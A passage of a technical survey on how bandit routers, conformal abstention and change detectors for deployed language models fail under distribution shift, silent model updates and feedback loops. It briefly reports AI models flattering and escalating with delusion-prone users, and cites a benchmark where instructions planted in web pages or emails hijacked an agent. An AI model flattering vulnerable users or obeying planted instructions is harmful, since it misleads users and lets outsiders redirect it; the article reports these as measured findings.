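# Reliability of Sequential Decision Methods in Deployed Language Models under Distribution Shift and Feedback

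## Sequential decisions and what their guarantees assume

A sequential decision method acts repeatedly, using what it observes after each action to choose the next. Statisticians first studied such methods for clinical trials, and websites later used them to decide which advertisement to show. Companies now use them with large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in reply to a prompt. Many of these methods have mathematical guarantees that depend on assumptions about how the data arise. These assumptions can fail under distribution shift, when the probabilities that govern the data differ from those the method assumes or learned from. They can also fail in a feedback loop, where a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or acts on.

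When a customer asks a customer-service assistant why a refund has not arrived, the system first decides which model should handle the request. A cheap model can deal with many questions, and using an expensive one for them wastes money. *RouteNLP* (2026) describes a router of this kind, which its developers piloted for eight weeks in one company's customer-service division, at about 5,000 queries a day. Next the system decides whether to answer or abstain, and abstaining usually means handing the conversation to a person. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a system that acts alone only above a threshold, set so that human operators would accept more than a target share, for example 90%, of its critical actions. The same system also raises alarms by tracking live metrics for each slice of traffic. When a metric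 crosses a limit, the system switches automation off for that slice and goes back to assisting a human operator.

The assistant also learns from customers' ratings of its answers, whether staff accept or edit its drafts, and whether tickets close or reopen. *MARS* (2026) lists user ratings, edit acceptance and task completion among the rewards that could train a router after launch. A company can use the same signals to update a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. These signals are proxy rewards, which are measurable substitutes for what the company really wants, to solve the customer's problem.

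Retraining does the same thing more slowly. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Airbnb support staff saw two candidate answers, possibly from different models, and their preferences and decisions to adopt an answer were fed back into training. Forty staff annotated more than 5,000 cases, and the update cycle fell from three months to weeks. Some companies deliberately limit this feedback. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) sends records of live conversations to review queues and never uses them to rewrite the rules or prompts directly.

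### The interaction history

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, offers a notation that covers all of these decisions. Interaction number $t$ is

$$X_t = (P_t, R_t, U_t),$$

where $P_t$ is the prompt with its context, $R_t$ is the response and $U_t$ is whatever feedback arrives afterwards from the user, a tool or the environment. The interaction history is the record of all prompts, responses and feedback up to a given moment, $\mathcal{H}_t = (X_1, \dots, X_t)$. The response is a random draw from a distribution $Q_t(\cdot \mid P_t, \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$ that depends on the model, on the rule for sampling its text and on the documents the system retrieves. The subscript on $Q_t$ matters, because any of those can change overnight. Finally, a score $S_t = \phi_t(X_t, \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$ boils each interaction down to a number worth tracking, such as 1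 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

In this notation the next prompt can depend on everything before it. A customer rephrases the question after a wrong answer about the refund but leaves after a right one. The software also pastes earlier turns into the new prompt. Prompts can also depend on other customers' conversations, for instance when somebody shares the phrasing that got them a quick refund online and others copy it.

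Xie distinguishes confidence from validity. Confidence comes from the model, as token probabilities or agreement among repeated answers. Validity belongs to a procedure, which is valid if its uncertainty statements mean what they are supposed to mean under the conditions of use. Validity has several levels, and Xie argues that the one that usually matters in deployment is validity over the whole stream $S_1, S_2, \dots$, for two reasons. First, prompts, users, retrieval sources and models change over time, so a guarantee for one isolated response does not cover later ones. Second, people ask again until they like an answer, and they use some outputs and drop others, so a guarantee that holds for a fixed number of looks may not hold for the looks people actually take.

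The article is an invited commentary and reports no experiment, so its argument rests on how these systems work. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) says that success on a task can depend on which tasks came before it in the same conversation. It also cites earlier work showing that benchmark questions that come in groups make an evaluation look more precise than it is. As a rough example, suppose an evaluation has 1,000 conversations of five turns each, and the outcomes of turns in the same conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The 5,000 turns then carry about as much information as 1,667 independent ones, and the true margin of error is about 1.7 times the one calculated by assuming all turns are independent.

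Counting conversations instead of turns would fix much of that, because strangers asking about unrelated orders may well behave almost independently. But regrouping doesn't help with a model update or a new refund policy, which affects every conversation at once. Xie's argument is hardest to answer in these cases.

### Three kinds of guarantee

For choosing between models, the usual guarantee concerns regret: the total reward lost compared with always using the best single fixed choice in hindsight. Let $r_{i,t}$ be the reward that model $i$ would earn on request $t$, and $I_t$ the model the system picks. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, work mainly with the version

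$$\bar{R}_T = \max_i \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T r_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^T r_{I_t,t}\right], \qquad \frac{\bar{R}_T}{T} \to 0.$$

In words: the average loss per request, against the best single model, shrinks towards zero. (Dynamic regret, which compares with the best choice at every moment, is a harder standard.)

One well-known method, the upper confidence bound rule, adds to each model's average reward a bonus that is large for models the system has rarely tried, and picks the highest total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and model $i$ falls short of the best by $\Delta_i$ on average, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's theorem gives

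$$\bar{R}_T \le \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \left(\frac{2c}{\Delta_i}\ln T + \frac{c}{c-2}\right)$$

for any setting $c > 2$ of the bonus. Suppose two models resolve 80% and 75% of requests, and $c = 3$. The bound is then $120 \ln T + 3$ lost resolutions. After 100,000 requests that is about 1,385, against 5,000 for a system that always uses the worse model. Early on the bound is useless, though. Until roughly 24,000 requests it exceeds what the system could lose by choosing the worse model every single time. At the 5,000 queries a day of the RouteNLP pilot, the success rates would have to hold still for about five days before the theorem had anything to offer.

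For answering or abstaining, the guarantee is an error rate at a chosen level. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in full, produces a set $C(q)$ of candidate answers to a question $q$. Coverage is the share of cases in which this prediction set contains the correct answer $y$, and the guarantee is

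$$\mathbb{P}\big(y_{n+1} \in C(q_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set contains the correct answer to the next question at least nine times in ten.

The method uses 999 past questions with known answers that the model did not train on. Each correct answer gets a score that is high when the model rates the answer implausible, and the 900th smallest score becomes the cut-off. For a new question, the method keeps every candidate answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the new question resembles the old ones, in the sense that its correct answer's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 possible ranks, the set includes the correct answer with probability at least 900/1,000. The proof does not depend on the model's quality, but a bad model yields large sets, so the assistant hands more questions to staff.

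The guarantee applies to average coverage over all questions, so coverage can be much lower for some types of question. If 90% of traffic concerns billing, with 93% coverage, and 10% concerns lost parcels, with 63% coverage, overall coverage is still 90%.

An assistant that abstains often needs a slightly different quantity, selective risk, the error rate among the questions a system chose to answer:

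$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}\big) \le \alpha.$$

The guarantee is that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the answers customers receive are wrong. The acceptance target in the operator-approval system above is similar in spirit, but uses operators' acceptance as a proxy for correctness.

For alarms, the guarantee limits false ones. Xie writes the alarm time as

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t(S_1,\dots,S_t) > b\},$$

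the first moment at which a statistic $W_t$, computed from the scores so far, exceeds a limit $b$. Write $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ for probability when no change ever comes. The guarantee is then

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau \le N) \le \alpha,$$

so that if nothing changes, the chance of any alarm within $N$ interactions is at most $\alpha$. Letting $N$ run to infinity extends the promise to the entire stream. Engineers often settle for less and require only a long average wait before a false alarm, $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau] \ge \gamma$, which the literature knows as the average run length. *E-detectors* (2022) defines the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of that wait.

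Controlling the average time to a false alarm does not control the probability of one. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) gives the example of independent tests that each signal with probability $1/\gamma$. The average wait is $\gamma$, but a false alarm is certain to occur eventually. With one test a day and $\gamma = 365$, the average run length is a year, and the chance of a false alarm within the first year is 63%. Controlling the probability of a false alarm is the stricter criterion, and it often means a longer delay before the detector notices a real change, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026). Some modern detectors use e-processes, which are running measures of evidence that stay valid however often one checks them.

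### The assumptions, from strong to weak

The strongest common assumption is that the data are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). Retraining relies on it. Under i.i.d. data, the error rate on $T$ collected examples and the true error rate differ by an amount of order $T^{-1/2}$, so four times as many examples halve the gap. Zaichyk (2025) writes in *Learning under Distributional Drift* that such guarantees collapse once the data-generating process changes. Simple change detectors also assume that data are i.i.d. during normal operation, the $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ above. If scores cluster within conversations even during normal operation, a detector calibrated for independent scores may raise more false alarms than its designer intended.

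Exchangeability asks for less. It is the assumption that the order of the data carries no information, so that every ordering is equally likely. Formally, for every permutation $\sigma$,

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the symbol means that both sides have the same distribution. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, but the converse fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a pair of yes-or-no variables in which (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, and (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the two changes nothing, so the pair is exchangeable, yet knowing one value helps to predict the other.

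The rank argument in conformal prediction requires only exchangeability. For the assistant, this condition holds exactly only when engineers shuffle an archive of old questions and test on some of them. That shuffle doesn't include next Monday's questions. If refund questions have been getting harder since the spring, a new question's score tends to rank near the top, and the proof fails because it assumes that every rank is equally likely.

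The logarithmic regret bound assumes that each action, here the choice of a model, has a fixed reward distribution, and that each use of the model draws from it independently of the past. The system's choices may depend on history in any way, so the rewards it sees need not be i.i.d. or exchangeable, and they will usually improve as the system settles on the better model. In this sense the assumption is weaker than requiring i.i.d. or exchangeable data, but only loosely, because with a single model it reduces to i.i.d. If a model changes but keeps its name, the assumption fails, and the average of old rewards estimates an outdated success rate.

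The weakest assumption lets the rewards be arbitrary, as if set by an adversary that knows the algorithm and all past choices but cannot see the current random choice. If the adversary could see that choice, no method could work, because the adversary could give the chosen model a reward of 0 and every other model 1. Over $T$ rounds the system would earn nothing, while the $K$ models would earn an average of $(1-1/K)T$ each. The best model would earn at least that average, so regret would grow in proportion to $T$. The system has to randomise for the same reason, since the adversary could work out a deterministic choice in advance. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists intermediate assumptions that constrain the adversary, for example by letting it change each reward only a little from round to round.

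It would be natural to conclude that a method built for adversaries is safe against anything. It is not, and the trouble lies in the definition of regret. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) separates an oblivious adversary, which fixes all losses before the start, from an adaptive one, which chooses each loss after seeing the earlier rounds. Customers are adaptive: how they behave today depends on how the assistant treated them last week. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that ordinary regret then compares the system with an impossible rival, one that plays a different action each round while the world goes on reacting to the system's own actions. They propose policy regret instead. With $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the loss in round $t$ after actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$,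 it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

The rival now lives with the reactions to its own behaviour.

Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret growing slower than $T$ against every adaptive adversary. Their proof uses an action $y$ that the algorithm plays in round one with some probability $p > 0$. The loss is 1 in every later round if the first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm loses about $pT$ on average, whereas playing any other action in every round would have lost nothing. Ordinary regret in the same game is zero, because all actions have the same loss in any given round. A similar problem arises in deployment when a customer gets one terrible first answer and never trusts the assistant again.

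If losses depend only on the last $m$ actions, a system can still limit its policy regret by holding each choice for a block of rounds longer than $m$ and learning from the block's average loss. Ordinary regret of order $T^{1/2}$ then becomes policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, which means slower learning. Nobody knows $m$ for a population of customers, but the method does not require it.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of feedback

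It helps to sort distribution shifts by which part of the data changed and who caused the change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the standard terms for what changed. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, here $P(q)$, the mix of questions, as when questions about late parcels multiply in December. Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, here $P(y \mid q)$. If the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the old answer becomes wrong even though customers ask the same questions.

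Both of those examples are external shifts, which would have happened whatever the system did. A self-induced shift is caused by the system's own outputs or decisions. If the assistant handles billing badly, customers with billing problems start to telephone instead, leaving the assistant with easier questions. This is a self-induced covariate shift, and it looks like improvement on a dashboard. Concept shift can also be self-induced, as when customers get used to long, apologetic replies over several months and start giving short ones low ratings. Krueger and colleagues stress that self-induced shifts can be welcome, as when a collision warning prevents the collisions it predicts.

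Zaichyk puts both causes on one scale. The quantity $C_T$ adds up how far the data distribution moves over $T$ steps, with one term for external movement and another for movement that the system's policy brings about. The gap between performance measured on the stream so far and performance under the next distribution is then at most of order

$$T^{-1/2} + \frac{C_T}{T}.$$

Collecting more data shrinks the first term but not the second, which stays the same if the distribution keeps changing at a steady rate. Zaichyk also proves that, for certain regular families of distributions, no sharper rate is possible, and that effects of the size of the second term can be impossible to identify from the performance record alone. The theory assumes that distributions vary smoothly, and an overnight policy change violates that assumption, so the formula is more useful for showing which factors matter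 than for calculating a number. Other researchers study the end state of the process, such as performative stability, in which a model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

A system's feedback determines how quickly it can notice any of this. Full feedback reveals the outcome of every action the system could have taken. The assistant has it before launch, when engineers send the same archived questions to every model and grade all the answers. In live use it mostly has partial feedback, which reveals only some outcomes. The extreme case is bandit feedback, which reveals only the outcome of the chosen action. For example, the customer rates the one answer on the screen, and nobody learns how the other model would have done. Airbnb's comparisons of two candidate answers fall between full and bandit feedback, since each comparison gives information about both answers.

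Under partial feedback, the data a system collects depend on the decisions it makes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) includes a category for such loops, and abstention is a clear example. Whenever the assistant hands a question to staff, it collects no rating for the answer it would have given, so it learns least about the questions it already avoids.

Delayed feedback arrives after the system has made further decisions. A customer may click thumbs-up on Monday and discover ten days later that the refund never came, after the assistant has given the same answer to thousands of others. Delay can also lower the quality of feedback. Zhao and colleagues compared staff who annotated cases during the conversation with staff who did so afterwards. When staff noted which knowledge the assistant had lacked, their agreement with reviewers was 76.5% during the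 conversation and 63.9% afterwards. For the other kinds of annotation, the delay made almost no difference.

For each of the assistant's decisions, the table lists the guarantees designers would like to invoke and the assumption most likely to fail in ordinary use.

| Decision | Guarantee | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model for each request | Regret grows slower than the number of requests | Each model keeps a fixed distribution of rewards |
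| Answering or abstaining | Coverage or selective risk at a chosen level | New questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions |
| Raising an alarm | Bounded probability of a false alarm | Scores in normal operation follow a known, stable pattern |
| Updating weights from reactions | Low regret, measured in the proxy reward | Reactions keep the same link to solved problems, whatever the system does |
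| Retraining on collected data | Error on collected data carries over to new data | Data are independent draws from one distribution |

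## Why the data keep changing in deployed language-model systems

How often these assumptions fail depends on how much the data change. People ask for different things over time, and answers change because providers alter their models, prices and tools. The system's own outputs also cause some of the change.

### Changes in what people ask

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured how much people's requests vary and how that variation affects model performance. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of about a million requests that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept 479,000 English opening messages with the models' answers and sorted them by time (12 periods with equal numbers of messages), by user group (based on how early people arrived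 and how often they wrote), and by place (nine cities and regions, such as Tokyo and California).

Seegmiller and Preum's test, LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift), pairs training data from one period, group or place with test prompts from another. It has 192 such pairs, built from 27 training sets. They fine-tuned (trained further) three small open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each training set, producing 81 models. They compared each one with a model that had the same starting point and the same amount of training data, but whose data matched the test prompts. Both models answered 100 test prompts per pair, and GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, picked the better answer or declared a tie.

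They compared the prompts themselves using MAUVE, a score that estimates how much two collections of text overlap after converting the texts into numerical vectors. Scores range from near 0 for collections that barely overlap to near 1 for collections that look alike. Random samples of WildChat score 0.96 against each other.

| Split by | Pairs | MAUVE | Lost to matched model | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
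| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss, meaning that the mismatched models lost 73% of their head-to-head comparisons with the matched ones, not that their accuracy fell by 73%. If both models explain a refund correctly but the matched one is always slightly clearer, the mismatched one loses every comparison without making a mistake.

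The effect of time alone was much smaller than the headline figure. Excluding ties, the matched model won about 54% of comparisons. This is partly because the two models trained on data from many of the same months. The matched model's data ran through the test period, and the other model's data ended in some earlier period. Losses grew as the gap between the training data and the test period widened. On prompts from four periods after its training data ended, one model lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%.

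The similarity scores predict the losses poorly. User groups look more alike than time periods do, yet losses between user groups were twice as frequent. Prompts from Tokyo and California score 0.54, the same as the average across time, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on Californian ones. Repetition may explain some of this. Heavy users often send one template repeatedly with small changes, so a model trained on their group has practically seen the test prompts already. A company that watched only a similarity score could miss an important shift.

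The prompts are real, so the evidence that requests change is solid, at least for a period when many people were new to chatbots. Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts and found that later ones tended to be longer and more exact about format. People may have been learning what the models can do, in which case some of the shift was caused by people's use of the models.

The evidence about performance is narrower. The models were small, each learned from at most 10,000 examples, and a single model judged every comparison. Frontier models train on far more varied data, and their performance may drop much less on unfamiliar prompts. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but that range of sizes is too small to show whether scale helps. The results apply most directly to small models that a company might fine-tune itself, for example on last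 year's customer conversations.

### Models that change behind the same name

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual causes of distribution shift: biased sampling, changing environments, new ways of describing the same thing, and categories missing from the training data. These all concern the data that reach a model. But many companies also rent their model through an API, and the provider can change the model.

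Providers announce some of these changes. Many offer an alias that always leads to the newest version of a model, and Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns customers that an alias can bring silent changes in behaviour and price. A more specific name can also come to lead to a different model. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, redirects requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Under its policy, the company does not redirect requests automatically if behaviour shifts a lot or the price rises by more than 10%, and instead gives customers two weeks to switch. *ContextEcho* (2026) records that the company's "DeepSeek-V3" endpoint served a later set of weights from March 2025.

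*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates changes that come with a date, such as redirects and retirements, from undated changes in how a provider runs a model. OpenAI gives six months' notice of dated changes for most models and about two weeks for previews, while Anthropic gives 60 days. These notice periods do not cover every interruption. For example, Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Undated changes are harder to plan for. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only one of seven hosts disclosed the numerical precision it uses for each model, which can affect both the model's answers and how far its confidence can be trusted.

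The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a test of whether 1,000 numbers were prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. Half the numbers were prime, but the June GPT-4 called nearly all 1,000 composite. It had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The March GPT-4 had scored only 60% without an instruction to reason step by step, so most of the drop came from a change in how the model responded to that instruction. The study shows that an update can break a working prompt, but it does not show how often models change without notice, because it compared labelled versions that developers could choose between.

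Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host. They recorded the probabilities of the answer's first token (a word or fragment) and counted only jumps far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although the observation period was too short to rule out one change every two or three years. When they asked providers about earlier cases, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

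*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), from a related team, followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but this is a rough figure because the period was short and two of the eight may share a cause. One of the eight matched Together AI's Mistral redirect. Neither method shows whether the answers got better or worse.

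Even the lower rate, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, matters for a small company. With two models, one of them changes about every seven months. A company with 100 requests a day needs eight months to reach the 24,000 requests at which the earlier regret bound starts to be useful, and by then one of the models has probably changed.

Some changes are large enough for users to notice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same API name, in August and October 2025. The tests used 14 opening prompts for conversations with a simulated user prone to delusions. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and escalation outweighed helpful behaviour such as pushing back by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by about as much, while ChatGPT-4o had hardly changed. Fourteen prompts is a small sample. *A Calibrated Instrument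 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI could point this API name at updated versions of the model.

A fixed version name should prevent such surprises, but there is weaker evidence that it sometimes fails to. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports eight runs of a test on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o in May 2026 and eight more in June. The main measure averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper attributes the change to a silent update, but a fault in the test software could also produce eight results of exactly zero.

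A second case involves a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the model began refusing two veterinary questions it had previously answered and changed how often it reasoned before answering. The paper points to the serving layer, the software between the API and the weights, which customers cannot keep from changing.

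Smaller changes in model outputs appear from one day to the next. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) finds that every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, several models' scores differed from their own earlier scores by more than half as much as they differed from other models' scores. The test ran in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, which may have increased the drift.

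The quality of a deployed model's answers can fall while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so bad answers clustered among particular users, and an average over all traffic would have understated the effect on them. Anthropic took a month to deploy a fix. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

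In spring 2026, changes to the products built around Claude made its performance worse. Fortune (2026) was reporting users' anger by mid-April, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the problem to three changes in Claude Code, its programming assistant, and related products. In March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut waiting times. Later that month, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. In April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. The API was unaffected, so a company that tested the model there would not have detected these problems.

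### Prices, new models, documents and tools

A price change can alter which model is best even if every answer stays the same. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a set of three models whose cost per request ranges from about $0.00003 to $0.015, and notes that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's input price by roughly half in 2024. Suppose the most expensive model resolves 80% of requests and the cheapest 75%. Over 100 requests, the expensive model costs about $1.50 more and resolves five more, so each extra resolution costs about 30 cents. If its price halves, each costs about 15 cents. A company that values an extra resolution at 20 cents would do better with the cheapest model before the cut and the expensive one after it. Prices can also rise without any action by the customer. Cloudflare (2026) announced that it would pass requests for the model Kimi K2.5 to its more expensive successor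 from 30 May.

When a host withdraws a model, its customers have to choose a new one. In August 2026, DigitalOcean retired several open models and recommended replacements, including a 397-billion-parameter model for customers using a 32-billion-parameter one (DigitalOcean, 2026). A router that has spent months learning about the old model has no data on how the new one performs on the router's traffic.

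The documents and tools that a system relies on also change. When a company rewrites its refund page, the assistant retrieves different text for the same question, and if the old page stays in the search index, it may retrieve both. Agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as web browsers and databases, depend on many sources that their operators do not control. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that web pages, emails and database records enter the same context as the system's instructions, so whoever edits them can change what the agent does. In one benchmark it cites, instructions planted in such material hijacked an agent built on GPT-4 about a quarter of the time. Those were deliberate attacks on an old model, and an ordinary edit would usually have less effect.

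### Four routes from output back to input

Most of these changes come from outside the system. Its own outputs can also return as inputs, by four routes:

1. The system's choices decide which outcomes anyone sees, as with the bandit feedback from which Taberner-Miller's router learns.
2. Developers train models on users' reactions to earlier answers, as OpenAI did for a 2025 update of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew.
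3. Text that models generate enters the training data of later models, sometimes on purpose, as when Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned small models on the answers of OpenAI's larger ones.
4. An agent's earlier reasoning, actions and tool results stay in its context and shape its next step, so one mistake can lead to another.

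## Choosing between models when their quality and price change

A router has to choose a model before it sees any answers, and afterwards it sees a reward only for the model it chose (bandit feedback). Researchers treat this as a contextual bandit problem. For each request, the router receives a context $x_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt, then picks one of $K$ models and observes that model's reward.

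The reward usually combines quality and price. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, use

$$r_t = w^q q_t - w^c \min(c_t/\tau,\, 1),$$

where $q_t$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, $c_t$ is the cost of the call, $\tau$ is a cap, and the operator sets the two weights. Averaged over eight benchmark tasks, their router scored 70.8%, against 68.5% for always using the largest model, at about a seventh of the cost. They trained it on stored results, hiding the scores of the models it had not picked. After training, the router always sends the same prompt with the same weights to the same model, so it can't react to a price cut or a silent update without further training.

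Other routers keep learning after launch, and many of them use the upper confidence bound rule.

### Why the rule works when rewards are fixed

We first ignore the prompts and assume that each model has a single, fixed success rate. After $n$ tries, a model's average is within $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ of its true rate with such high probability that we can treat this as certain for all $T$ requests. The router adds this margin to each model's average and picks the model with the highest total.

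Suppose it picks model $i$, which falls short of the best model by $\Delta_i$. The total for $i$ must then be at least as high as the best model's total, which is at least the best model's true rate. But the total for $i$ is at most its own true rate plus twice the width. So twice the width must be at least $\Delta_i$, which means

$$n_i \le \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

The interval shrinks with every try, and the router stops picking model $i$ after at most about $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ tries. Each try loses $\Delta_i$ resolutions on average, so the total loss is at most about $8\ln T/\Delta_i$. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 and 100,000 requests, the router sends at most about 9,200 requests to the worse model and loses at most about 920 resolutions.

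This bound is logarithmic in $T$ for a given gap, but it grows as the gap shrinks. Very small gaps cause little loss, because each mistake adds almost nothing to it. The worst gap is of order $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$, where the loss is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. A guarantee that covers every gap therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to the same factor.

Contexts make the rule more useful without changing its logic. In the linear version, the expected reward of model $a$ is $x_t^\top\theta_a$, where $x_t$ is the context and $\theta_a$ is a list of weights that the router estimates. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard regret for $d$ features as $O(\sqrt{dKT\log(T/d)})$. The guarantee requires one fixed function to give the expected reward of every model on every prompt throughout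 the run, so the best model can differ between prompts but can't change over time for the same prompt.

### What old data do after a change

The proof relies on the average being close to the model's current success rate. The average is close to the mean of the success rates the model had each time the router tried it, which equals the current rate when rewards are fixed. After a change the two differ, and more data from before the change would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

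Suppose model A has averaged 0.9 over 1,000 requests when it silently falls to 0.6, while model B stays at 0.8. Ignoring exploration and noise, A's average after $n$ more requests is

$$\frac{900 + 0.6n}{1000+n},$$

which takes 500 more requests to fall to 0.8. Over those requests the company loses about 100 resolutions. The delay is always half the length of the history, so after 10,000 good requests it would be 5,000. This is how a single change can make regret grow in proportion to $T$: the longer the system has run, the longer it goes on making the same mistake.

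Discounting older results shortens the delay. If each new request multiplies the weight of all earlier results by $\gamma = 0.99$, A's average $n$ requests after the fall is about $0.6 + 0.3\times 0.99^n$. It drops below 0.8 after 41 requests, and the loss is about eight resolutions.

Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that methods that keep all their data can still fail after a change, even if they explore. In one example, a rule usually picks the option with the best average but explores at random on a fixed share of requests. In a run of $T$ requests, one option always gives a reward of 1/2, while the other gives 0 in the first half and 1 in the second half. The rule prefers the first option until it has collected as many new successes from the other option as old failures. Since it explores at the same rate in both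 halves, there is at least an even chance that it never collects enough. The rule loses at least $T/8$ whatever its share of exploration, because exploring more shortens the delay but wastes more requests. They also construct a single change that gives the upper confidence bound rule linear regret.

A drop in model A's quality is easier to detect, because the router is using A and records every new failure. If B improves to 0.95 instead, the router cannot detect the change until it next tries B. Garivier and Moulines proved in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) that any method with logarithmic regret under fixed rewards can have regret of order $T/\log T$ or worse when rewards change abruptly. Such a method is efficient under fixed rewards because it tries a poor model only about $\log T$ times, but this leaves long gaps in which an improvement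 goes undetected.

### The price of forgetting

Forgetting old results makes estimates noisier when the models' quality is stable. With $\gamma=0.99$, a discounted average is never more precise than an ordinary average of 199 results, however long the system runs. If two models resolve 80% and 75% of requests and, for simplicity, the router can try both on every request, the discounted averages would still rank them in the wrong order about 12% of the time. Ordinary averages over 1,000 requests would do so less than 1% of the time.

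A slower discount is often a better compromise. The counts of model changes in the previous section imply that a company with two models and 100 requests a day might see a change about every 21,000 requests. Over that stretch, $\gamma = 0.99$ would lose about 120 resolutions by ranking the models wrongly, and $\gamma = 0.997$ would lose about 15. After a fall like A's, the slower discount would take about 135 requests to react and lose about 27 resolutions, compared with eight for the faster one. In total, the slower discount loses about 40 resolutions between changes, and the faster one loses about 130. A real router would do worse with either discount because it has less data on the model it rarely uses.

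### How much drift must cost

Ordinary regret can hide these losses. Suppose one model succeeds 80% of the time in the first half of a run and 60% in the second, and another does the reverse. A system that always uses the first model has zero regret against the best single choice, since both average 70%. Yet a system that switched at the right moment would have reached 80%. Dynamic regret counts the difference:

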